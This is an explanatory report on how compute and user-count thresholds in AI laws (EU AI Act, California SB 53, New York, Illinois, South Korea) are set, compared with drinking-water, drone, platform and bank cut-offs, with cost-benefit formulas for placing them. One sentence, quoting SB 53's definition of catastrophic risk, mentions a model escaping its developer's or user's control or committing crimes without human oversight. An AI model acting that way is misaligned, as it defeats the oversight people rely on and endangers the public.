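# Compute and deployment thresholds for AI oversight: how cut-offs are set and how they can be justified

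## What a threshold is and which ones AI laws use

A regulatory threshold, or cut-off, is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and imposes a duty on whoever exceeds it. Many kinds of law use thresholds. For example, a water supplier has to test its water once it serves enough people, a bank faces stricter supervision once its assets pass a certain sum, and an online platform takes on extra duties once it has enough users. Since 2023, governments have also used thresholds to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to identify frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most of these thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26.

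"Frontier model" has no single definition. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) distinguishes definitions based on relative capability from those based on computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses relative capability. Under its definition, a general-purpose model is on the frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on common benchmarks or in tests of dangerous abilities. This definition stays current as models improve, but a developer can apply it only after the model has been built and compared with others. According to Rijo, legislators prefer to count computing operations because the count is easy to calculate and hard to falsify.

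### Metric, value and duty

A threshold has three parts: a metric (the quantity it measures), a value, and a duty. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the metric is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, the value is 10^26, and the duties include publishing a report when the developer releases the model. Complaints about a threshold often concern only one of these parts. Critics who think 10^26 covers too few models want a different value, while those who think the number of operations is a poor guide to danger want a different metric, whatever the value. If the problem is paperwork, the legislature can lighten the duty without changing the value.

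The metric is usually a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the thing regulators care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to state the outcome they want, design the threshold to fit it, and keep the option of replacing the metric as well as updating the cut-off value.

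"Threshold" can also mean a limit on what developers may build, which nobody may cross whatever precautions they take. The EU's AI Act, the American state laws and the Korean law contain no such limit. New York and Illinois come closest. From January 2027, a large company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a company that files it and pays the charge may train a model of any size.

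A threshold can also be a level of harm at which government may intervene. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has put off most investigations and fines under the country's new AI law for at least a year, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary by the US International Trade Administration. The ministry made an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life, regardless of the model's size.

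SB 53 also contains figures for harm, which are easy to confuse with its threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping the control of its developer or user. These figures determine which dangers a developer has to plan for and, in part, which incidents it has to report, but not which developers have duties.

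Confusing the three leads to bad arguments, because errors in each have different consequences. If a trigger for duties covers a harmless model, the developer has to spend or give up something to meet the duty. If a limit on building covers the same model, nobody can use it. If a harm level is set too high, the damage happens before anyone acts.

### Training compute and deployment scale

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The AI Act's definition, quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

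FLOP here means the total number of operations, whereas chip makers advertise speed in operations per second. Accounts of the laws sometimes confuse the two. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, gives the Korean value as 10^26 operations per second, though the same sentence describes it as cumulative. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^20 operations per second reaches a total of 10^26 in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

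For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model reads. The 6 comes from the work each token causes. To predict the next token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, another four. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

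Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The same model would have reached the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to reach California's.

Developers choose both inputs before training starts, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross a threshold. Pinsent Masons note that the AI Act's recitals rely on this, since training takes enough planning that a provider should know before finishing a model that it will cross the threshold. SB 53 covers a developer who has started training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

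The formula covers only the main training run, but the American state laws count more. Under SB 53, the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries out responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones) and other material modifications by the developer. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model passes the 10^26 threshold and legally becomes a frontier model partway through the second stage. The state laws also count integer operations, so switching to whole-number arithmetic doesn't reduce a developer's total.

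Deployment scale means how widely people use a model, counted in users, business customers or volume of use. Unlike training compute, it is unknown before release and can rise or fall from month to month, so a company can cross a user threshold without changing the model. AI laws use deployment scale much less than compute, but the EU's and South Korea's laws both include it.

### The thresholds now on the books

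Legislatures and regulators had adopted the following by December 2026.

| Law | Metric | Value | Duty | Legal effect of the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute | 10^23 FLOP or more | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Indicative: other features of the model can outweigh it | Applies since August 2025 |
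| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Presumption that the provider can try to rebut | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 or more | The systemic-risk duties, if the Commission designates the model | Presumption of high market impact, one criterion among several | Applies since August 2025 |
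| California, SB 53 | Training compute, including later modifications | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents; large companies also publish and follow a safety framework | Part of the definition of a frontier model; no rebuttal | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California; large companies also file a disclosure statement | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
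| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to New York; large companies also undergo a yearly outside audit | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, safety duties | Training compute | 10^26 FLOP or more | Run a risk-management programme and an incident-response system | One of three conditions, all of them necessary | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly on hold |
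| South Korea, AI Basic Act, foreign companies | Average daily users in Korea | 1 million or more | Appoint a local representative | Enough by itself; revenue tests are alternatives | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly on hold |

These laws differ most in the "legal effect" column. In the EU, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high impact capabilities. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the official text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments, which left the 10^25 figure unchanged. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the figure as an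 initial one, meant to capture the most advanced models.

Article 52 allows a provider to contest the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification and the duties apply.

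The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results in capability tests (including how autonomous it is), its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Reaching that number does not designate a model automatically, but the Commission can decide to give a popular model that was cheap to train the same duties as a much larger one.

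The 10^23 threshold is weaker still. It comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 to explain which models count as general-purpose. To count, a model should have at least that much training compute, generate language, images or video, and perform a wide range of tasks competently. As Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes, a model below the threshold may still qualify if it is general enough, and one above it may not. For example, a model that only predicts the weather is likely to fall outside the definition however much compute was used to train it. By the formula above, a model with only 1.1 billion parameters reaches about 10^23 FLOP when trained on 15 trillion tokens, so many models far from the frontier meet the compute threshold.

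California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general-purpose output and many possible uses) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer cannot avoid the definition by showing that a model is harmless, and officials cannot add a smaller model because it looks dangerous. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this shared definition a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

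All three states place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers, and New York's main penalty clause also covers only them. In either state, a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a report on it, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

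New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. Pozza, Scott and White report that the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Unlike the New York and California laws, it requires a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer.

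There is no such federal statute, though several bills on frontier AI are before Congress. The figure of 10^26 first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used it to decide which companies had to report on their models to the government. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

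In South Korea, the safety duties apply only to models that meet all three conditions Eichen lists: training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Article 32 of the Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, as Chambers and Partners' *A blueprint for AI governance* explains, and the ministry fills in the details through notices and guidelines. In August 2026 the notice that implements Article 32 was still a draft, and BSA (2026), a software industry association, urged the ministry to delay it until a review of the whole Act was finished. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

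Korea's threshold for foreign companies is the clearest case of deployment scale triggering a legal duty. A company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it averaged at least one million daily users there over the last three months of the previous year, or if it meets either of two revenue tests. The duty is administrative and gives the authorities someone in the country to deal with, but having a million users does not bring a model under the safety rules.

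The same model can therefore face very different duties under different laws. The provider of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model described earlier has to notify the Commission and either accept the systemic-risk duties or argue against them, while the American state laws do not treat it as a frontier model. If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP turns out mediocre, its developer still has all the duties that California sets for a company of its size. In the EU, the provider could cite the poor results to argue for an exception. In Korea, the model would probably fail the state-of-the-art condition, so the safety duties would not apply.

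## How older laws arrived at their numbers

AI thresholds are too new to have much of a track record. Thresholds in other fields are older, and regulators published their reasoning for some of them. Four are useful comparisons: the population figures in US drinking water law, the weight above which US drone owners must register, the number of users that makes an online platform "very large" in the EU, and the asset size at which a US bank faces stricter supervision.

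### Drinking water: 25 people and 10,000 people

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 covers public water systems, which it defines as systems with at least 15 service connections or 25 regular users. Ownership makes no difference, so a trailer park with its own well can qualify, though a private well serving one family does not. The Act gives no calculation for the figure of 25.

Water systems serving 10,000 people or fewer still have to meet the limits on contaminants, but in 1996 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to look for treatment methods they can afford each time it sets a new standard. If the EPA finds none, a small system can apply for a variance, which is permission to use a cheaper method that removes less of the contaminant.

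The arsenic rule shows most clearly why small water systems are treated differently. The limit had been 50 parts per billion since 1975, before scientists classified arsenic as a carcinogen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. In January 2001, EPA published a limit of 10 parts per billion in *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance*. Many utilities objected that EPA had badly underestimated the cost. The agency postponed the rule, reviewed the science and the economics, and kept the limit at 10.

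A later study of the rule's costs, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Arsenic*, gives EPA's original estimates by system size. In systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, the agency expected the yearly cost per household to rise by $38 to $327. In larger systems, it expected a rise of $0.86 to $32. The highest estimate is about 380 times the lowest, though both are for the same reduction in the legal limit.

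Most of the difference comes from fixed costs. Suppose that equipment, testing and a trained operator cost $60,000 a year however many customers a system has. Each household would pay $300 in a system serving 200 households, but only $3 in one serving 20,000. Real treatment costs rise with the volume of water, but more slowly than the number of customers. The health benefit per household depends on how much arsenic was in the water, not on how many households the system serves. Treatment is therefore harder to justify on cost in smaller systems, even though each customer is in just as much danger. This makes population served a sensible metric for a duty with large fixed costs.

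Exempting every small system, however, would have left the rule with few systems to regulate. EPA estimated that about 3,000 of the 54,000 community water systems would need to treat their water, along with 1,100 of the 20,000 systems that serve places such as schools and workplaces. Of the affected systems, 97% served fewer than 10,000 people. The agency judged that affordable treatment existed for every class of small system, so it offered no variances for arsenic.

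EPA weighed costs against benefits when it chose the arsenic limit, but it had no say in the cut-offs of 25 and 10,000, which were already in the statute. It put the total cost of the arsenic rule at about $181 million a year, or roughly $14 for each of the 12.7 million people in the affected systems. WaterWorld's *EPA releases 10 ppb final arsenic rule* reports that the agency expected the rule to prevent 19 to 31 cases of bladder cancer and 5 to 8 deaths from the disease each year, among other benefits. EPA considered a limit of 3 parts per billion technically feasible but chose 10 because the benefits of the stricter limit would not have justified its cost.

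### Drones: 250 grams

American law requires owners to register their aircraft, and a drone counts as an aircraft. Until 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, did not enforce this rule against hobbyists. That October it announced a task force to design a simple registration system and say which drones to exempt. The 25 members included drone makers, retailers such as Walmart and Best Buy, and pilots' associations. They considered speed, altitude, payload and equipment, but settled on weight because owners would find it easy to understand and apply.

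The FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) gives the calculation behind the number. A British defence study, cited in a later American report, put the chance of death at 30% when an object strikes a person's head with 80 joules of energy. The task force started from that estimate and worked out how heavy a drone has to be to hit the ground with that much energy.

A falling object stops accelerating once air resistance balances its weight:

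½ × ρ × S × C × V² = m × g

Here ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg per cubic metre), S the area the drone presents to the air (0.02 square metres, or 10 cm by 20 cm), C the drag coefficient (0.3), V the speed, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). The energy of the impact is ½ × m × V². Substituting for V² gives

energy = m² × g ÷ (ρ × S × C)

Setting the energy to 80 joules gives a mass of about 245 grams and a speed of about 25 metres per second, or 57 miles per hour. The task force rounded the mass to 250 grams.

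The result depends heavily on assumptions about air resistance. The task force also calculated that a drone falling from 500 feet in a vacuum would reach 54.6 metres per second. At that speed, a 54-gram object carries 80 joules. If air resistance is included and the drone's shape stays the same, energy rises with the square of the mass, so a 500-gram drone would land with about 330 joules.

The next step was to estimate how often a 250-gram drone would kill someone on the ground:

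deaths per flight hour = S × D × E × L ÷ T

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| S, area of the drone | 0.02 square metres |
| D, population density | 0.0039 people per square metre (10,000 per square mile) |
| E, share of people outdoors and exposed | 0.2 |
| L, chance that a hit is lethal | 0.3 |
| T, average time between failures | 100 hours |

This comes to 4.7 × 10^-8, or one death in about 21 million flight hours. The task force compared this with an acceptable risk of around 10^-9 for commercial air transport and an actual risk of around 5 × 10^-5 for general aviation, which is mostly private flying. It concluded that the drone figure was "reasonably acceptable".

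The task force derived the weight from the 80 joules and only afterwards checked the death rate it implied. That rate is 47 times the airline figure and about a thousandth of the general aviation figure, so whether 250 grams passes depends entirely on which of them is the right standard. Some members asked why drones should have to be safer than general aviation. One answer is that most people who die in private flying chose to be on board, whereas a pedestrian under a drone has accepted no such risk.

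Weight also matters less in the second formula than one would expect. If every hit were fatal, L would rise from 0.3 to 1 and the rate would reach only 1.6 × 10^-7, still about 320 times lower than general aviation's. But flying over farmland with 10 people per square mile would cut the rate by a factor of 1,000. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017), a critique of the task force's work (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system), argues on similar grounds that safety depends almost entirely on factors such as the pilot's skill and the number of people exposed. It also calls the injury estimates unrealistically pessimistic. The task force's assumption of a dense city was already cautious, since the rules barred flights over unprotected bystanders. It was less cautious in leaving out collisions with aircraft, which it did because it had no data on them.

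The task force hardly considered costs when it chose 250 grams. The FAA had asked whether the benefits to aviation safety clearly outweighed the costs of registration, but the task force met for only three days and said it had no time to assess the effect on hobbyists. It did keep the duty light, with a free online form and one registration number for all of a person's drones. There was also a good deal of bargaining behind the formula. Some members thought 250 grams was too low because it would catch toys, others wanted no exemption at all, and several pointed out that other countries used or were considering 1 or 2 kilograms. The members often settled such disagreements by vote.

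They did all agree that the FAA should not reuse the number to restrict how people fly, unless safety required it. Within five months, another FAA committee had recommended letting drones under 250 grams fly over people without meeting any performance standards (GCN, 2016). According to the 2017 critique, regulators in other countries also followed the American figure without examining the assumptions behind it.

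### The Digital Services Act: 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to some of their data. The threshold is 10% of the EU's population, which was about 450 million when the Commission drafted the law.

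In its impact assessment for the Digital Services Act, the European Commission argued that the biggest platforms have become public spaces in practice and that the harm they can do grows with their audience. It considered identifying these platforms by assessing each one's impact on society, but expected that to be slow, subjective and open to legal dispute. It also rejected company size and turnover as criteria because the risk comes from a platform's reach, so a small firm with 45 million users would pose it too.

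The Commission gave weaker reasons for the 10% cut-off than for counting users. It cited a German law with special duties above 2 million registered users (2.5% of the population), an Australian inquiry that used 1 million monthly users (4%), and the EU's copyright directive, which has lighter rules for start-ups with up to 5 million monthly visitors (1%). Applied to the whole EU, those percentages would have put the cut-off between 4.5 million and 18 million users. The Commission chose a much higher figure and called it "a reasonable estimate for a significant reach". It acknowledged that it had not based the number on any particular risk, such as illegal content or election manipulation.

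The draft contained even less explanation of the threshold. In November 2020 the European Commission's internal quality reviewers asked it to explain how it had determined the 10% and which platforms the threshold would cover (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2020). The Commission replied that it had added information on the threshold to the main report and an annex. At least part of the published justification was therefore added after the Commission had chosen the number.

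In its final assessment, the European Commission found that the platforms with more than 45 million users were the same ones that academics and others consulted on the law considered most dangerous. The Commission could therefore defend the number by pointing to the companies it covered, without knowing how much harm a platform does at 45 million users or at 20 million.

The estimated costs don't justify a particular cut-off either. The Commission estimated that a very large platform would spend €40,000 to €86,000 a year on risk assessments and €55,000 to €545,000 on audits. The total, €95,000 to €631,000, is between 0.2 and 1.4 cents per user for a platform with 45 million users. For a platform with a tenth as many users, the same total would still be at most 14 cents per user. These figures exclude the cost of reducing the risks, which the Commission said could range from almost nothing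 to significant amounts. If that cost is large, it could justify a high cut-off, but nobody had estimated it.

The law ties the 45 million figure loosely to the EU's population. The Commission has to change it only if the population moves at least 5%, or about 22 million people, from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, according to a European Commission report, *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Because the population has stayed within a 5% band since the 1990s, the figure is in practice nearly fixed.

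The same report concludes that the threshold is well calibrated. The Commission had by then designated 23 platforms and two search engines, more than it had predicted, and had withdrawn one designation. It also designated newcomers quickly. The shopping site Shein opened to outside sellers in the EU in June 2023, reported 108 million monthly users the following February, and was designated two months later. More recently, the Commission designated WhatsApp's channels feature, which had 51.7 million EU users in the first half of 2025, according to the American broadcaster WKZO. This is good evidence that the number of users is a workable metric and that the Commission can act on it fast. It is weaker evidence for choosing 45 million rather than 20 million, since the Commission did not compare the harm done by platforms above and below the cut-off.

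### Banks: from $50 billion to $250 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the wider economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Those banks had to pass stress tests (simulations of a severe recession), hold more assets they could quickly turn into cash, and plan for their own orderly closure.

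In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the figure to $250 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, most of the stricter standards ended for banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could still apply most of them to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion if it saw a need, and they remained automatic above $250 billion.

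Neither law contains a formula for its number. The fivefold increase was a change of policy, and the words "regulatory relief" in the later law's title indicate its purpose. Inflation alone would have raised $50 billion in 2010 to only about $58 billion in 2018. The middle band, where the regulator decides, looks like a compromise between members of Congress who wanted to exempt those banks and others who wanted to keep them covered.

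Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in that band when it failed on 10 March 2023, with about $212 billion in assets. It served mainly technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as deposits grew, and it put most of the money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and depositors began to leave. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits.

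The review compares the rules that applied to SVB with those that would have applied without the 2018 law and the regulations that followed. The Federal Reserve estimated the effect of several of these rules.

| Requirement | Rules at the time of failure | Earlier rules | What SVB would have faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test by the Federal Reserve | First test due in 2024, then every two years | First test in 2020, then every year | Four years' earlier scrutiny |
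| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Not yet required | Required in full | 83% of the required amount in February 2023, about $14 billion short |
| Enough stable funding for a year | Not yet required | Required in full | Requirement met |
| Paper losses on securities available for sale | Bank could leave them out of its capital | Bank had to deduct them | Main capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1% at the end of 2022 |

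Much of the measurable difference comes from a second threshold, based on foreign exposure, that the public argument rarely mentions. Under the earlier rules, the full liquidity requirement and the deduction of paper losses applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB's foreign exposure reached that level in 2020. The $50 billion threshold would mainly have brought earlier stress tests, capital planning and a plan for closure. The Federal Reserve dropped the foreign-exposure test when it rewrote its regulations in 2019. Bankregblog's *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* points out that some of that year's changes went further than the new law required.

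The review concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). It puts the bank's own managers first among the causes. It also blames supervisors for underestimating the problems and acting slowly on those they found, as well as the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision.

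Critics think the rules mattered less. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that no capital requirement could have withstood a run that fast. The figures partly support this, because the missing $14 billion in liquid assets is about a tenth of what depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service reports another argument, that ordinary supervision, which covers banks of every size, was more likely than the stricter standards to catch SVB's problems. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Federal Reserve's inspector general did not blame the looser rules for weaker supervision, except during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. That exception weakens the case for the 2018 law, which released banks of that size from most of the stricter standards.

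The Federal Reserve's best reply to the critics is that SVB would have behaved differently under the old thresholds. Annual stress tests from 2020 might have exposed its weaknesses while there was still time to raise capital or buy safer assets, and a comparison based on its final balance sheet cannot show that. But as the review acknowledges, SVB might also have limited its size or its foreign business to stay under those thresholds. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that the changes left the bank weaker and less closely watched, but it does not establish that the $50 billion threshold would have saved it.

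The delay in applying stricter rules did as much damage as the size threshold itself. SVB entered the Federal Reserve's group of large banks, those with $100 billion or more, in February 2021. Because the rules allowed long transition periods, the stricter standards that still covered banks of that size took effect only in July 2022, and the first stress test would have come two years after that. This was too slow for a bank that had tripled in size in two years. Supervisors also knew about many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

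### Calculated, proportional and negotiated numbers

Of the four, only the drone threshold rests on a risk calculation, and the people who developed it still had to choose a level of lethality and vote on the result. The 45 million figure was set as a share of the EU population. The bank figures came from political negotiation, and the two population figures in water law probably did too, since Congress wrote both into the statute. The arsenic limit came from the fullest weighing of costs and benefits, but it determines how clean the water must be rather than which systems the law covers.

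How a number was chosen affects how it can change. Anyone with better data on drone failures can rerun the task force's formula and argue for a different weight. The platform threshold changes with the EU's population, but not with how dangerous platforms are. The bank threshold wasn't tied to anything measurable, and it stayed at $50 billion for eight years until a new majority in Congress raised it to $250 billion.

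## Using costs and benefits to place a cut-off

None of the four older cut-offs was set by comparing a duty's cost with the harm it prevents at each size. Economists have worked out how to make that comparison, mostly for value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. Nearly every country with a VAT exempts firms below some level of sales, and the costs and benefits of the tax are already measured in money. With a few changes, the same method works for safety rules.

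### When harm grows with size

Start with a duty that costs every firm the same amount, and suppose that the harm it prevents is proportional to the firm's size. Let F be the firm's yearly cost of complying, A the regulator's yearly cost of supervising it, and b the harm the duty prevents per unit of size. Regulating a firm of size s then prevents b × s of harm and costs F + A. The benefit exceeds the cost for every firm larger than

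s = (F + A) ÷ b

Suppose that each year a duty costs an online platform $900,000 and the regulator $100,000, and prevents 10 cents of harm per user. The cut-off belongs at 10 million users. If the duty also costs the platform 5 cents per user, the net benefit falls to 5 cents per user and the cut-off rises to 20 million. If that per-user cost is 10 cents or more, the duty isn't worth imposing on a platform of any size. Fixed costs also explain the lighter treatment of small water systems.

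The number of firms of each size doesn't appear in the formula. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, shows why, using parcels that New Zealanders order from abroad. (GST, the goods and services tax, is New Zealand's VAT.) If the government raises the exemption slightly, it loses the tax on each newly exempt parcel and saves the cost of processing it. Both amounts are multiplied by the same number of parcels, so the number cancels out. To collect as much as possible after expenses, the government should start taxing at a parcel value of

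processing cost per parcel ÷ tax rate

New Zealand did not collect the tax on a parcel when it came to less than NZ$60, which at a rate of 15% exempted parcels worth less than $400. The customs service explained that below $60 it would spend more on collection than it received. That would require each parcel to cost $60 to process, which Creedy considers unrealistically high. When the tax rate rose from 12.5% to 15% in 2010, the government also raised the minimum tax from $50 to $60, so the exemption stayed at $400. Under the formula, if processing cost $50 a parcel, the exemption should have fallen to about $333.

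Creedy adds that no cut-off is best on purely objective grounds, because someone has to decide how much a dollar of public revenue is worth compared with a dollar left to the taxpayer. The best-known formula for a VAT threshold, which Michael Keen and Jack Mintz published in 2004, includes that judgement as a separate term.

To derive it, take a firm exactly at the threshold, with yearly sales of z. Let τ be the VAT rate and v the share of the firm's sales that is value added, meaning sales minus taxed purchases. The firm then pays τvz in tax. Let A be the government's cost of administering the tax for one firm, Γ the firm's cost of complying, and δ the value to society of a dollar in the government's hands, compared with a dollar in private hands. Exempting the firm costs the government τvz in revenue but saves it A, and each of those dollars counts δ times. The firm keeps τvz and also saves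 Γ. At the best threshold the loss equals the gains:

δτvz = δA + τvz + Γ

Solving for z gives the formula as Lungun (2025) prints it in *Finding the Optimum Value-Added Tax Threshold of Small and Medium Businesses*:

z = (δA + Γ) ÷ ((δ − 1)τv)

Higher administrative or compliance costs raise the threshold, while a higher tax rate or a larger share of value added lowers it. The value judgement δ has a large effect. Suppose A and Γ are both $100, the tax rate is 15%, and value added is half of sales. The threshold is then $28,000 if a public dollar is worth $1.10 in private hands, and about $6,700 if it is worth $1.50. As δ approaches 1, the threshold rises without limit because the reason to move money from firms to the government disappears.

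The term δ − 1 appears because a tax moves money from one party to another, and society gains only the difference in value. Society gains the full value of preventing a poisoning or a bank failure, so a safety regulator can use the simpler formula, (F + A) ÷ b. But the regulator needs an estimate of b, and harm prevented is much harder to measure than tax revenue.

Collecting VAT costs money, so early advisers were wrong to recommend setting the threshold as low as possible. When Egypt extended its VAT to wholesalers and retailers in 2001, the number of registered firms tripled but revenue didn't rise to match, according to a study quoted in Satterthwaite's *On the Threshold*.

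### When size is only a proxy

Every firm above the VAT threshold owes tax, but most of the firms or products that a safety rule covers may be harmless, and greater size only makes danger more likely. The regulator therefore needs to know what share of them is dangerous at each size.

Let F now be the full cost of applying a duty to one case, including the regulator's share, and let B be the harm the duty is expected to prevent if that case is dangerous. If a share p of the cases at a given size is dangerous, the duty prevents p × B on average. It is worth its cost when p × B is at least F, so the cut-off belongs at the size where

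p = F ÷ B

An audit that costs $10 million and averts $1 billion of harm if a model is dangerous breaks even when 1% of models are dangerous, so its cut-off should be set at that point. A notice to the regulator that costs $100,000 and averts $100 million breaks even at 0.1%. The notice prevents a tenth as much harm but costs a hundredth as much, so it is worth requiring for models that are much less likely to be dangerous.

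The next step is to turn those shares into sizes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of dangerous AI models rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in training compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Share dangerous (invented) | Harm a $100,000 notice prevents, on average | Harm a $10 million audit prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.01% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10^25 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $1 million |
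| 10^26 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10^27 | 10% | $10 million | $100 million |

The notice is worth its cost from 10^25 FLOP and the audit from 10^26, so no single threshold suits both. If both duties started at 10^25, each audit would cost ten times the harm it prevents on average. If both started at 10^26, the regulator would receive no notice of many models for which a notice is worth the cost. A law with several duties should therefore usually have several cut-offs, and the duties that prevent the most harm for their cost should start at the lowest compute. The EU's AI Act follows this order, requiring documentation from 10^23 FLOP and risk management above 10^25.

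B is the harm the duty prevents, which is easy to overestimate because it is usually much less than the harm a dangerous model could do. If a dangerous model would cause $5 billion of damage and an audit has a 20% chance of preventing it, B is $1 billion. If the chance is only 2%, B is $100 million, and the audit's cut-off should be where 10% of models are dangerous. Duties also overlap. If the notice already prompts precautions that prevent $600 million of the $1 billion an audit would have prevented, the audit adds only $400 million, and its cut-off moves up to where 2.5% of models are dangerous.

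Even at the right cut-off, most of the models covered may be harmless. If 1% are dangerous, 99 of every 100 audits find nothing to prevent, yet the 100 audits together cost $1 billion and prevent $1 billion in harm. Critics who point out that a threshold covers mostly safe models have shown that it is over-inclusive, but not that it is too low. To show that it is too low, they would need evidence that the share of dangerous models near the cut-off is below F ÷ B.

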